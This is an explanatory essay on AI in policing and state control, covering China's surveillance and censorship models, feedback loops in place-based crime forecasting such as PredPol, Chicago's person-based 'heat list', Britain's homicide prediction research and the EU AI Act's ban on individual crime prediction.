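Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as warnings of a boycott. The study includes only episodes that were reported in the news.

Beraja and colleagues considered whether censorship could explain their results. They cite research showing that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and they found very similar numbers in other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. Their results were also much the same for protests, demands and threats, although some of these are more politically sensitive than others. Censorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but underreporting could still explain part of it. For example, witnesses might become more reluctant to talk to reporters once they know that cameras can identify them.

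Even if the count is accurate, it doesn't measure discontent. A thunderstorm or a camera can keep farmers from protesting the loss of their land without returning it to them. The study compares how often people act when the weather is similarly favorable to unrest, so its result suggests that AI made people less likely to act on their grievances or made it easier for police to stop them. Only a second measurement, such as an anonymous survey, could show whether the grievances had also become less common.

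The authors describe the effect as political control and don't claim that people became more content. They suggest that police use the technology to identify, crack down on and deter people who might take part in unrest. They say they don't believe that China's stability rests mainly on AI, but they argue that the process sustains itself, because firms that win police contracts after unrest go on to develop more software, including for commercial customers, and are more likely to start exporting.

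The type of repression may explain why their finding seems to conflict with the one from Bangladesh, where repression came before more protest. Police quietly using a camera to find someone and visit them at home is very different from officers beating students in public. Surveillance may reduce unrest partly because it gives other people less to be angry about.

### The digital dictator's dilemma

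Facial recognition requires data on who people are, while forecasting unrest also requires data on what they think. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the more a government represses people, the less useful information its AI has to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang called this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

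*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes Yang's test of AI censorship, not of protest forecasts. Yang scored ten million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content, which came close to what real censors do. The AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people start saying things they had kept to themselves.

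Suppose 1,000 people in a city are ready to protest over a factory closure. A model finds 90% of those who say so plainly online, 10% of those who only hint at it with jokes or puns, and none of those who keep quiet. Then police question some of the people who posted, and the others become more careful, which could affect the model's forecast.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Say so plainly | 800 | 200 |
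| Hint at it | 0 | 500 |
| Keep quiet | 200 | 300 |
| Found by the model | 720 | 180 + 50 = 230 |
| Recall | 72% | 23% |

Just as many people want to protest as before, but the model now misses more than three-quarters of them. Its developer might not notice, because if human censors labelled the test posts and recognised only the plainly worded ones, the model would still find 90% of the posts they recognised.

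The police could tell the model to flag anything that looks slightly suspicious. Suppose it then finds half of the hints, which raises recall to 43%, but also flags 2% of the 100,000 other people who post in the city. It would flag 200 more potential protesters, along with 2,000 people who were only joking or complaining about something else. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a calibration dilemma, because a low threshold for action creates a backlash among people who were wrongly targeted, while a high one makes the government miss real threats. They think this dilemma pushes governments into cycles of tightening and sudden loosening.

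### Ways round the missing data

Yang found that collecting more posts barely helped. A model trained on ten times as many cautious posts still has no examples of how people write when they stop being cautious. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang also says that better algorithms and more computing power aren't enough.

The model's accuracy improved much more when Yang added posts from Twitter, where Chinese-language users discussed similar subjects without Chinese censorship. Governments that suppress free speech at home may therefore benefit from free speech abroad. Farrell points out that people writing in Chinese on Twitter don't talk quite as people in China would if nobody were censoring them. Twitter posts could probably supply some of the missing vocabulary, but they wouldn't show who in a particular county was angry about a factory.

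Governments can also ask people privately what they think. Some authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read, and Farrell thinks petition systems serve a similar purpose. Both avoid spreading discontent in public. But someone who is afraid to post online may also be afraid to answer a pollster honestly, and local officials can keep petitions from reaching the central government.

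### Can AI mislead the government that uses it?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn an old weakness of dictatorships, their wish to concentrate all information in one place, into a decisive advantage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued almost the opposite, that models would repeat the errors in figures that officials had manipulated. Democracies have biased models too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose them. Where nobody dares to tell rulers about a mistake, a model may go on "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

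A government that blames foreign agents for protests might have its police watch people with relatives abroad. The resulting feedback loop would appear to confirm what the leaders already believed.

Farrell later described the article's claims as plausible but unproven, and saw Yang's experiment as the first serious test of a similar argument. The experiment supports the claim that bad data makes models worse, but it doesn't show that leaders believe the models' output or make worse decisions as a result.

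Waight, Yang and several colleagues (2026) found that media coordinated by the Chinese state influence the answers of language models, even models the government doesn't regulate. An official who asked such a model about the public mood might therefore get back some of the government's own propaganda.

One reader of Farrell's post doubted Yang's assumption that people reveal their true opinions in a crisis. That doubt is reasonable, since people in a crowd may also exaggerate or say what those around them want to hear. Another reader argued that the Chinese government has lasted since 1949 without especially good data, thanks to a loyal elite and close ties between the party and the army, and can keep relying on informants and reports from local officials. That may well be true of the government's survival, but it is less convincing as an account of how the government learns about grievances,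 since the complaints are often about the local officials themselves.

The results of *AI-tocracy* suggest another reply, that a government may not need to understand people to control them. Facial recognition can help police find people who attended the last protest, even if no officer knows why they were angry. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, discusses the related worry that AI could remove existing limits on autocrats' repression. This is compatible with Yang's findings. Self-censorship makes it harder to anticipate a protest by first-time protesters over a new grievance, but it does much less to hide people whose faces are already in a police database.

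## Crime forecasts by place in the United States

American police departments that forecast crime by place have mostly used their own records, without news reports or social media. The best-known tool was PredPol, from a company founded in 2012. Almost sixty US cities were using it by 2015, according to *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023). Its founders published the formula and trial results, so researchers could test how its forecasts might affect the police records used for later forecasts.

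### From crime reports to patrol areas

PredPol divided a city into squares about 150 metres across and scored each one from the times and places of past crimes. It used no information about the residents. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the formula, which they adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks:

score = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω × e^(−ωt)

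Here μ is the square's background rate of crime, and t is the number of days since each past crime. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the extra risk fades. The aftershock idea makes some sense for crime, because burglars often return to the same area.

If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 (both made-up values), a block with a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, or about four a year, scores 0.01 + 0.018 = 0.028 the day after a burglary, almost three times its usual level. A week after the burglary, it scores about 0.02.

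In Los Angeles the software recalculated the scores at 4 a.m. every day from the previous 365 days of reports. It usually put the 20 highest-scoring squares for each 12-hour shift on a map, and officers visited them when they had time between calls. On average, 97% of the squares on a map appeared again the next day, and 62% appeared 30 days later.

### Drug records and drug use in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested what the formula would do with records that reflect where police look for crime. They chose drug offences because people report their own drug use in a national health survey, which gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the police. They combined the 2011 survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city, then compared the estimates with police records from 2010.

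Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but two largely poor and non-white areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's formula on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. The formula would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

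A second simulation added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the software sent officers, and fed the larger numbers back into the formula. The software then estimated a higher and higher probability that most crime was in the places it had already chosen. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can't show how much extra crime Oakland's officers would have recorded.

PredPol didn't forecast drug crime, so the simulation doesn't describe what PredPol did in any city. The company told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that drug crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers", which is a good reason to leave them out. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a group that analyses human rights data, that the argument applied to any crime recorded more fully in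 some places than in others.

Other critics objected that the estimates placed drug use at people's homes, though people also use drugs elsewhere. Lum answered that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. Drug use away from home could explain part of a 200-fold gap, but probably not most of it.

### Two neighbourhoods and an urn

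*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback loop with a simple model. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains a ball for every recorded incident, marked with the neighbourhood's letter. Each morning somebody draws a ball, sends the officer to that neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident, another ball with the same letter goes into the urn. In the simplest version, residents report nothing, and the officer discovers incidents at each neighbourhood's true crime rate.

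Suppose a visit to either neighbourhood has a 10% chance of turning up an incident, but the record starts at 60 for A and 40 for B because police used to patrol A more. Over 1,000 days the officer spends about 600 in A and 400 in B, and discovers 60 and 40 incidents. The record is then 120 to 80, and A still has 60% of it. Other patrol rules give different results:

| Patrol rule | Record after 1,000 days | Record after 10,000 days | A's final share |
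|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shares in the record | 120 to 80 | 660 to 440 | 60% |
| Always go to the higher count | 160 to 40 | 1,060 to 40 | 96% |
| Toss a coin | 110 to 90 | 560 to 540 | 51% |

Only the coin brings the record close to the true 50%. The figures in the first row are averages, and a single run could drift either way. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, the share usually ends up between 50% and 70%. With 6 and 4, it could easily be anywhere from 30% to 86%. The true crime rates don't affect it, however long the patrols continue.

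Always sending the officer to the place with the higher count is worse, because the officer never returns to B and can't discover that it has as much crime as A. Sending officers to the 20 highest-scoring squares is closer to this rule than to drawing balls, although new reports from residents could still add squares to the map.

Now suppose B has twice as much crime, so that a visit there turns up an incident 20% of the time. B should get two-thirds of the patrols. If patrols follow the shares, B's count grows twice as fast as A's in percentage terms, and the record develops roughly like this:

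| Total incidents | A | B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 180 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 540 | 180 | 360 | 67% |
| 8,100 | 810 | 7,290 | 90% |

The record reaches the correct share at 540 incidents but doesn't stay there, because the extra patrols in B keep adding extra incidents to it. If the officer always goes to the area with the higher count, A gets every patrol from the first day, even though B has twice as much crime.

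Ensign and colleagues prove that the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if the rates are as close as 10% and 11%. But at those rates, if it starts with 40 recorded incidents and the other neighbourhood starts with 60, it would take more than 100 trillion incidents for its share of patrols to reach 90%.

Patrols concentrate in one neighbourhood much faster if crime rates are further apart or if old incidents drop out of the record, as they did after a year in PredPol. In a simulation based on two Oakland neighbourhoods, each recorded incident had a 1% chance of being dropped every day. Within 1,000 days, the neighbourhood with more crime was getting all the patrols, although its correct share was 57%.

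### Correcting for where the officers went

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard some discovered incidents, and to discard more of them where police patrol more. Let p be the share of patrols that go to A, and let a and b be the chances of finding an incident on a visit to A and to B. On an average day the patrols add:

A: p × a

B: (1 − p) × b

The ratio between these depends on p, so the record partly measures the patrols. Now keep each incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the *other* neighbourhood:

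A: p × a × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × b × p

Both lines contain p × (1 − p), which cancels out, so new incidents enter the record in the ratio a to b wherever the officer went. In the first example, the officer discovers 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. The filter keeps 40% of the 60 and 60% of the 40, which is 24 from each. If B has twice as much crime, the officer discovers 80 incidents there and the filter keeps 48, twice as many as in A. The old 60 to 40 record matters less as new incidents accumulate.

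A department can apply the filter without changing the forecasting software, because the filter works on the input data. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol 300 times with Oakland's drug data. Without the filter, the forecasts swung widely and didn't settle at the correct split. With it, they were still noisy but varied around that split.

The filter works only if officers sometimes visit both neighbourhoods. If every patrol goes to A, the filter discards everything officers find there, and nobody learns anything about B. The filter also requires officers to behave the same way everywhere. If they search everyone they meet in A and nobody in B, the filtered record will still make A look worse.

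### When residents report crimes too

Residents report crimes wherever the officer happens to be, and this weakens the loop. Suppose B again has twice as much crime as A, and that the software counts reported and discovered incidents at half weight each. Over 100 days, residents' reports add 5 to A and 10 to B. If y is the share of patrols sent to B, discoveries add 5 × (1 − y) to A and 10 × y to B. The record settles when B's share of the new entries equals its share of the patrols:

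y = (10 + 10y) / (20 + 5y)

The solution is about 0.73, which means B gets about 73% of the patrols. The correct share is 67%, and without reports from residents B would eventually get 100%. Reports from A keep arriving even if officers stop going there, so the record never comes entirely from B. But the discoveries still come mostly from B, which keeps its share too high.

The effect depends on what share of incidents the police discover themselves. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), around 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. If officers discovered about 6% of incidents in the example, B would get 67.5% of the patrols, less than one percentage point too many. The loop is therefore probably weak for burglary and car theft, which were among PredPol's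 targets, and strong for drug possession, which victims seldom report.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

The calculation above assumes that residents report the same share of crimes everywhere. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested what happens when that share varies by place. They used Bogotá because its chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 people across all 19 urban districts whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. The American national survey doesn't publish figures for districts within a city.

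Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime based on these figures and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the crimes that victims would have reported. The training data included no arrests, so crimes that officers discovered themselves couldn't have caused the errors. The predicted hot spots still moved away from districts with a lot of crime but little reporting and towards districts where people reported more. For example, a district with 100 robberies and a recording rate of 0.1 has 10 on record, while one with 60 robberies and a rate of 0.3 has 18, so the software would send patrols to the second.

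It's hard to say which neighbourhoods would lose out in an American city. Reporting rates are considerably higher in American cities than in Bogotá, and they aren't always lower in Black communities. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings.

The way police behave can also change how much crime people report. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research showing that residents' willingness to report crime depends more on whether they see the police as just and legitimate than on whether they think them effective. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) describes a study that found New Yorkers made fewer calls to the city's 311 line in neighbourhoods where police used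 more force. The 311 line handles things like potholes, but if people also stopped reporting burglaries, aggressive patrols would appear to have reduced crime.

### The Los Angeles trials

The main evidence in PredPol's favour comes from trials in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the software and a crime analyst separately produced maps of squares to patrol, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. Officers didn't know there were two kinds of map. The trials targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

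The software forecast crime better than the analysts did. In one division, Mohler and colleagues tested the software's map and the analyst's map, each on days when officers didn't have it. The software's squares contained 4.7% of the crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%, while randomly chosen squares would have contained about 1%. In two police districts in Kent, England, the software predicted 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crimes as the analyst.

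Mohler and colleagues also estimated that patrols using the software's maps reduced crime by 7.4%, or about 4.3 crimes per division per week. The estimate for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. But Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) later acknowledged in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the figures are too imprecise to show that the software prevented more crime than the analysts did.

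The 7.4% figure is also weaker evidence than a trial usually provides, because the researchers randomised the maps but not the time officers spent in the squares. The estimate comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time. Officers went to the squares when they had no calls to answer, so they would have had more time to patrol them on quiet days, when there would have been less crime anyway. Mohler and Brantingham also co-founded PredPol, and three of the other researchers sat on its board of advisors.

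Akpinar and colleagues summarise two other trials, which used different forecasting methods. One in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), the study of the Pittsburgh trial, reports that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. The study focused on crimes whose reporting is less likely to depend on whether police are nearby. It identified long-standing hot spots with a simple moving average of past crime counts, which captured more crime on average than models of PredPol's type.

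### Who gets arrested

Brantingham and colleagues used arrest records from the Los Angeles trials to check for racial bias. The racial make-up of arrests didn't differ significantly between days with the software's map and days with the analysts' map. Total arrests in each division were similar or slightly lower on the software's days. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the software's squares as inside the analysts', but the software's squares had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

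This suggests that the software didn't make arrests more biased than they were with human analysts. But the Los Angeles analysts also worked mainly from maps of recent crimes. If officers following either map went too often to the same neighbourhoods, the comparison wouldn't show it. The Markup (2021) analysed PredPol's predictions for 38 jurisdictions and found that they fell disproportionately on poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues say that they can't tell from their study whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that the results might be worse if a model used arrests or offences that police have more discretion over.

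Jabri, who isn't a founder of PredPol, studied a large jurisdiction that she agreed not to name. On 20 November 2019 the jurisdiction added burglaries to the crimes that PredPol's software used, and officers started receiving new maps. The software kept calculating the old maps in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with similar squares that they no longer saw.

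The patrolled squares had about three fewer serious crimes per 1,000 squares, but larger racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime, the disparity was larger because police arrested fewer white people. For traffic incidents, there was weaker evidence that they arrested more Black people. Patrols also seemed to increase the number of recorded traffic incidents. The direction of a model's feedback loop therefore depends on the type of crime it is trained on. The same patrols would lower an area's score in a model trained on robberies but raise it in one trained on traffic offences.

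### Eighty predictions a day in Plainfield

The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol but says it never used the software to direct patrols. Officers had hardly ever acted on the predictions, which made them unusually easy to check. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched the type, place and shift of a reported crime. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

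These percentages make the software look worse than it was. It made about 80 predictions a day, but the city recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in almost ten months, or slightly more than one a day. Even if each crime had matched a different prediction, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct.

The share of crimes that the software predicted, 34 out of 336 or 10%, is more informative. This is close to the 9.8% that Mohler and colleagues reported for one of the Kent districts and better than their 4.7% in Los Angeles, although the methods and areas were different. The Plainfield results are therefore compatible with the founders' claims about accuracy. A department would still have to decide whether predicting one crime in ten was worth sending officers to 80 places a day. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year, and Captain David Guarino said the money could have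 gone to a mentoring programme for children.

Newark, also in New Jersey, used its forecasts differently. Its software combined crime records with land-use data and showed that many aggravated assaults were happening in vacant lots. A housing organisation used this to decide which lots to develop first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. The Markup doesn't give figures for later assaults, but these changes could remove a cause of the crimes without sending more officers to record them.

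### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, no longer exists. In 2023, the magazine Wired reported that the company would close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it hadn't bought any of Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but it had bought another forecasting tool, HunchLab, in 2018.

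It is unclear how many departments were still using forecasts by place in 2025 and 2026. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) calls predictive policing one of the most debated strategies in its series, so the approach is still at least a policy question. Researchers also continue to simulate it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compares systems for Baltimore, but assumes that the police database includes every crime that happened and that the reporting rate is the same in every neighbourhood. The paper lists both assumptions as limitations and warns that the direction of the bias could change over longer periods.

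The evidence is clearer for a 2026 system that selects people instead of places. In September 2026, the technology blog Techdirt described a 404 Media investigation into "predictive policing" units run by the US Border Patrol. The units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If police record what they find in these stops, the records will mostly cover drivers the units had already selected.

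## Chicago's scores for people likely to be involved in a shooting

Between 2012 and 2019 the Chicago Police Department scored individuals by how likely they were to be involved in a shooting. The department called the result the Strategic Subject List, which newspapers nicknamed the "heat list". Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model, and federal grants of $3.8 million paid for the work. The idea came from research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had found that committing crimes with violent people raises a person's own risk of violence.

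### Who got a score

The fullest account of the programme is the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Everyone police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, even if the arrest was for speeding. A person who had survived a shooting but had no arrests didn't get one, because the department gave identification numbers only to people it had arrested and fingerprinted. One aim was to find likely victims, and this rule excluded some of them. By July 2018 there were 399,412 scores, equal to about 15% of the city's population.

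The fifth version is the best documented, and its scores ran from 0 to 500. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, a description of the data it released in 2017, names eight inputs: how often someone had been the victim of a shooting, how often they had been the victim of an aggravated assault or battery, their arrests for violence, for illegal weapons and for drugs, their gang affiliation, their age at their latest arrest, and the trend in their recent criminal activity. Race and sex weren't inputs.

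The score mostly measured youth. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, found that age explained about 89% of the variation in scores. A police spokesman said that people came to the department's attention at 250 and above, but 72% of those scored were in that range. That group included 89,160 people with no arrest or shooting in the released data. The inspector general's account implies that police had arrested these people too, so the released data may count only some kinds of arrest.

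### One number for two kinds of risk

The later versions predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. Suppose a young man who was shot outside his home has an 18% chance of getting shot again and a 2% chance of shooting someone. His neighbour, who carries a gun for a gang, has a 2% chance of getting shot and an 18% chance of shooting someone. Both would get the same score. The wounded man may need somewhere else to live, while the neighbour may need a warning from the police, and an officer who sees only the score can't tell them apart.

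Testing the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. If police treat the wounded man as a gunman and somebody then shoots him, the forecast counts as correct.

There were reasons to combine the two risks. Many people who shoot others also get shot, and a victim may retaliate. Shootings are also rare, so a broader label gives the algorithm more cases to learn from. But the department could still have calculated a separate score for each risk and shown officers both.

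Police also record the two groups in the label, victims and gunmen, at different rates. Suppose there are 100 shootings, each with one victim and one gunman, and police record every victim but arrest only ten of the gunmen. The label then marks 110 people, 100 of them victims, so a model trained on it will mainly predict who gets shot. In *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, slides for a 2024 workshop, Hollywood similarly describes the Chicago models as largely victim prediction systems that people took for a list of "bad guys".

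The department's rules encouraged that reading. A police order in force from 2016 to early 2019, which the ACLU of Illinois (2025) posted among its court exhibits, lists ten criteria for choosing people for a programme of tougher prosecution. One is being on the Strategic Subject List, and another is having been the victim of a shooting. A man who had been shot could therefore meet one criterion as a victim and another because the shooting had raised his score.

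Police also used the list to guide "custom notifications", in which officers, community members and social service workers visited people at high risk. The visitors offered help and warned of the penalties for further violence. According to the Office of Inspector General, people who received a notification could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if they had never been convicted of anything.

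### What the 2013 pilot changed

The first version was much simpler and predicted only who would become a homicide victim. It used two counts: how many people arrested with the subject had later been killed, and how many people arrested with someone who had been arrested with the subject had later been killed. In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list and told district commanders to act on it.

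Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the pilot for the research institute RAND. The department had refused to choose people at random, but its staff had left some people with high scores off the list, which made a comparison possible. The researchers started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrests, police contacts and risk score. After weighting, the group was worth about 273 people statistically. The results for the following year were:

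| Outcome | Likelihood for listed people, relative to the comparison group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Murdered | 1.04 | No |
| Shot | 0.80 | No |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Any of the weapon outcomes | 1.18 | No |

The list therefore didn't measurably protect anyone. Murders in the city were falling, but the fall had begun before the list existed. But the study couldn't have detected a modest benefit, since only three of the 426 people on the list were murdered. The city had 405 homicide victims that year, so even saving all three would hardly have changed the total.

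The increase in arrests is also based on small numbers. Nine listed people were arrested, compared with five in the matched group. If the list had no effect, at least one of five independent tests would still produce a result this strong about 5% of the time. The effect is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 2.88.

The pilot was also a poor test of prevention. Commanders got almost no guidance, and most simply told their officers to make contact with listed people. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for their districts, and the list was absent from more than two-thirds of them. Only one of the 22 districts made visits with someone who could arrange services.

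### How arrests could confirm the list

The police told the researchers that the extra arrests happened because officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If the people they arrested were guilty, the list helped to solve crimes, which Saunders and colleagues count as a possible benefit. But because officers used the list to find suspects, arrests can't be used to check the list's accuracy.

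Suppose listed people commit 100 shootings and everyone else commits 100. Detectives check the list first, so they solve 20 of the shootings by listed people and only 10 of the others. Two-thirds of those arrested are on the list, although listed people committed only half the shootings. A model retrained on these arrests would attribute twice as many shootings to listed people as to everyone else.

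Arrests can also raise a person's next score, because arrests for violence are an input. The Office of Inspector General found that the model counted an arrest the same whether a court convicted the person, acquitted them or never heard the case. Forecasts by place have the same feedback loop, but here it follows a wrongly suspected person even if they move. The loop affects the victim half of the label much less, because looking through a list of suspects doesn't change who has been shot.

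In 2016 the police said that more than 80% of the people arrested for shootings that year were on the list, along with 117 of the 140 people arrested in one drug and gang raid, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil had already complained, in mathbabe's *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), that the police arrested people on their list and then cited those arrests as proof of its accuracy.

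The police also said that more than 70% of the people shot were on the list. Her objection doesn't apply to this figure, but a RAND commentary reproduced by the AI Incident Database pointed out that nobody had independently verified it. It's also unclear whether "the list" means only the highest scorers or everyone with a score. The police superintendent blamed much of the violence on about 1,400 people, but a New York Times analysis cited by Posadas found that the 1,400 highest scorers were involved in less than 20% of the city's gun violence in 2016. The police figure is easier to believe if it covers all of the roughly 400,000 people with a score. But in that case it is weak evidence about the model, because 79% of the homicide victims in the pilot year had a criminal history, and a list of everyone arrested recently might do nearly as well.

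### The department's defence and the end of the programme

The Chicago Police Department replied to the evaluation within days. *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) argued that RAND had studied only the first months of an early version, and that the fifth version was more than three times as accurate. It also pointed out, correctly, that RAND had tested how police used the predictions and not the model itself. The model's developers reported that 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a high rate for such a rare event, although about seven in ten were not involved.

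This defence would be stronger if outsiders had tested the later versions. The Office of Inspector General found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five. It also found that:

- Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept his old score.
- Some records were plainly wrong, such as those showing criminal activity after a person's death.
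- One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought they all were. The data identified 16% as confirmed gang members.
- Every sworn officer could see the scores, and some arrest reports mentioned them. Senior staff said no outside agency had access, but the sheriff's office did.

In 2019, the sixth version of the model replaced the scores with five risk tiers. On a web page about that version, the Chicago Police Department said the model was never a factor in arrests or other enforcement decisions. The department may have been describing how it wanted officers to use the model. But in August 2019 its order on tougher prosecution still referred to the old list.

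The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant ended. It had no plan to pay for the model with its own money and hadn't yet received the algorithm from the university. Lack of money and planning may have contributed to the closure as much as the criticism did. In January 2020, the inspector general recommended, among other things, removing the old scores from police databases.

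### Person-based prediction after Chicago

By 2024 American police rarely used such models, according to Hollywood, who suspects that departments feared the legal and reputational risks of seeming to punish people for things they hadn't done. He also gives examples of police scoring people by simpler methods. Los Angeles police identified "chronic offenders" partly by how many contacts they had already had with officers, then told patrols to look out for them, so each stop strengthened the case for another. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office scored people on arrests and suspicions, and journalists reported intimidation and harassment.

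*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022) used police records on almost 644,000 people to predict only who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people at highest predicted risk, 13% were shot. This is lower than the 29% reported for the old list, but the model predicts a narrower outcome, and police can't make its predictions come true by arresting someone. The researchers also found that the model accurately captured differences in risk between demographic groups, even though its inputs included arrests.

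The UChicago Crime Lab (2021) has used risk assessment to help find men for READI Chicago, a programme for those at the highest risk of gun violence. The lab gives the organisations that look for these men only publicly available information, and doesn't share its risk data with the police. This makes it much harder for officers to treat predicted victims as suspects.

Police can also work with high-risk people without an algorithm. In focused deterrence, they warn members of violent groups directly and offer them help. The R Street Institute cites a review of two dozen evaluations in which most such programmes clearly reduced violence. But as Saunders and colleagues point out, police and community workers chose the participants, so these results are evidence for the intervention and not for computer scores.

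### Britain's homicide research

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice was studying how to predict who would commit murder. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* draws on documents from freedom of information requests. The Homicide Prediction Project began in January 2023 at the request of the prime minister's office, with the Home Office and the police forces of London and Greater Manchester as partners. Greater Manchester Police shared data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses and missing people. The ministry expected "health markers", such as mental illness, addiction and self-harm, to have "significant predictive power".

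The ministry told Computing, in *Government's 'murder prediction' tool is based on 'racist' data*, that the project was still research into ways to improve the risk assessments that prisons and probation services already use. By then it had renamed the project "sharing data to improve risk assessment". According to the technology site Fudzilla, officials also insisted that the tool used only records of people with at least one conviction. That seems inconsistent with the list of people in the Manchester data, unless the ministry received records of people without convictions but left them out of the model.

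Improving existing assessments is a reasonable aim. The ministry's own research found that a tool judges and probation officers already rely on is less accurate for Black offenders than for white ones. But the documents also mention "future operationalisation", and in October 2024 the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024) stated that nobody had reviewed the project internally.

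Murder is a clearer target than "party to violence" because it doesn't mix committing violence with suffering it. But the two could still be confused if the inputs include a record of abuse or self-harm and that record raises someone's estimated risk of killing. Murder is also very rare, so most warnings would be false alarms, as in China's search for potential attackers. Even on Chicago's first list, where people were 233 times as likely to be murdered as residents with no criminal record, more than 99% survived the year.

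It is unclear whether the project has moved beyond research. In September 2026 the Government Office for Science's *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals* (2026) summarised a meeting on a related subject, including how to identify violence-fixated people and which interventions have had robust evaluations. It reviews evidence and doesn't announce a scoring system.

### The EU's ban on predicting individual crime

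The European Union's AI Act restricts this kind of prediction. Article 5(1)(d) bans selling or using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on "their personality traits and characteristics". Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their behaviour or reliability. The Act's preamble lists examples of traits that can't justify such a prediction by themselves, including nationality, number of children, debt and type of car.

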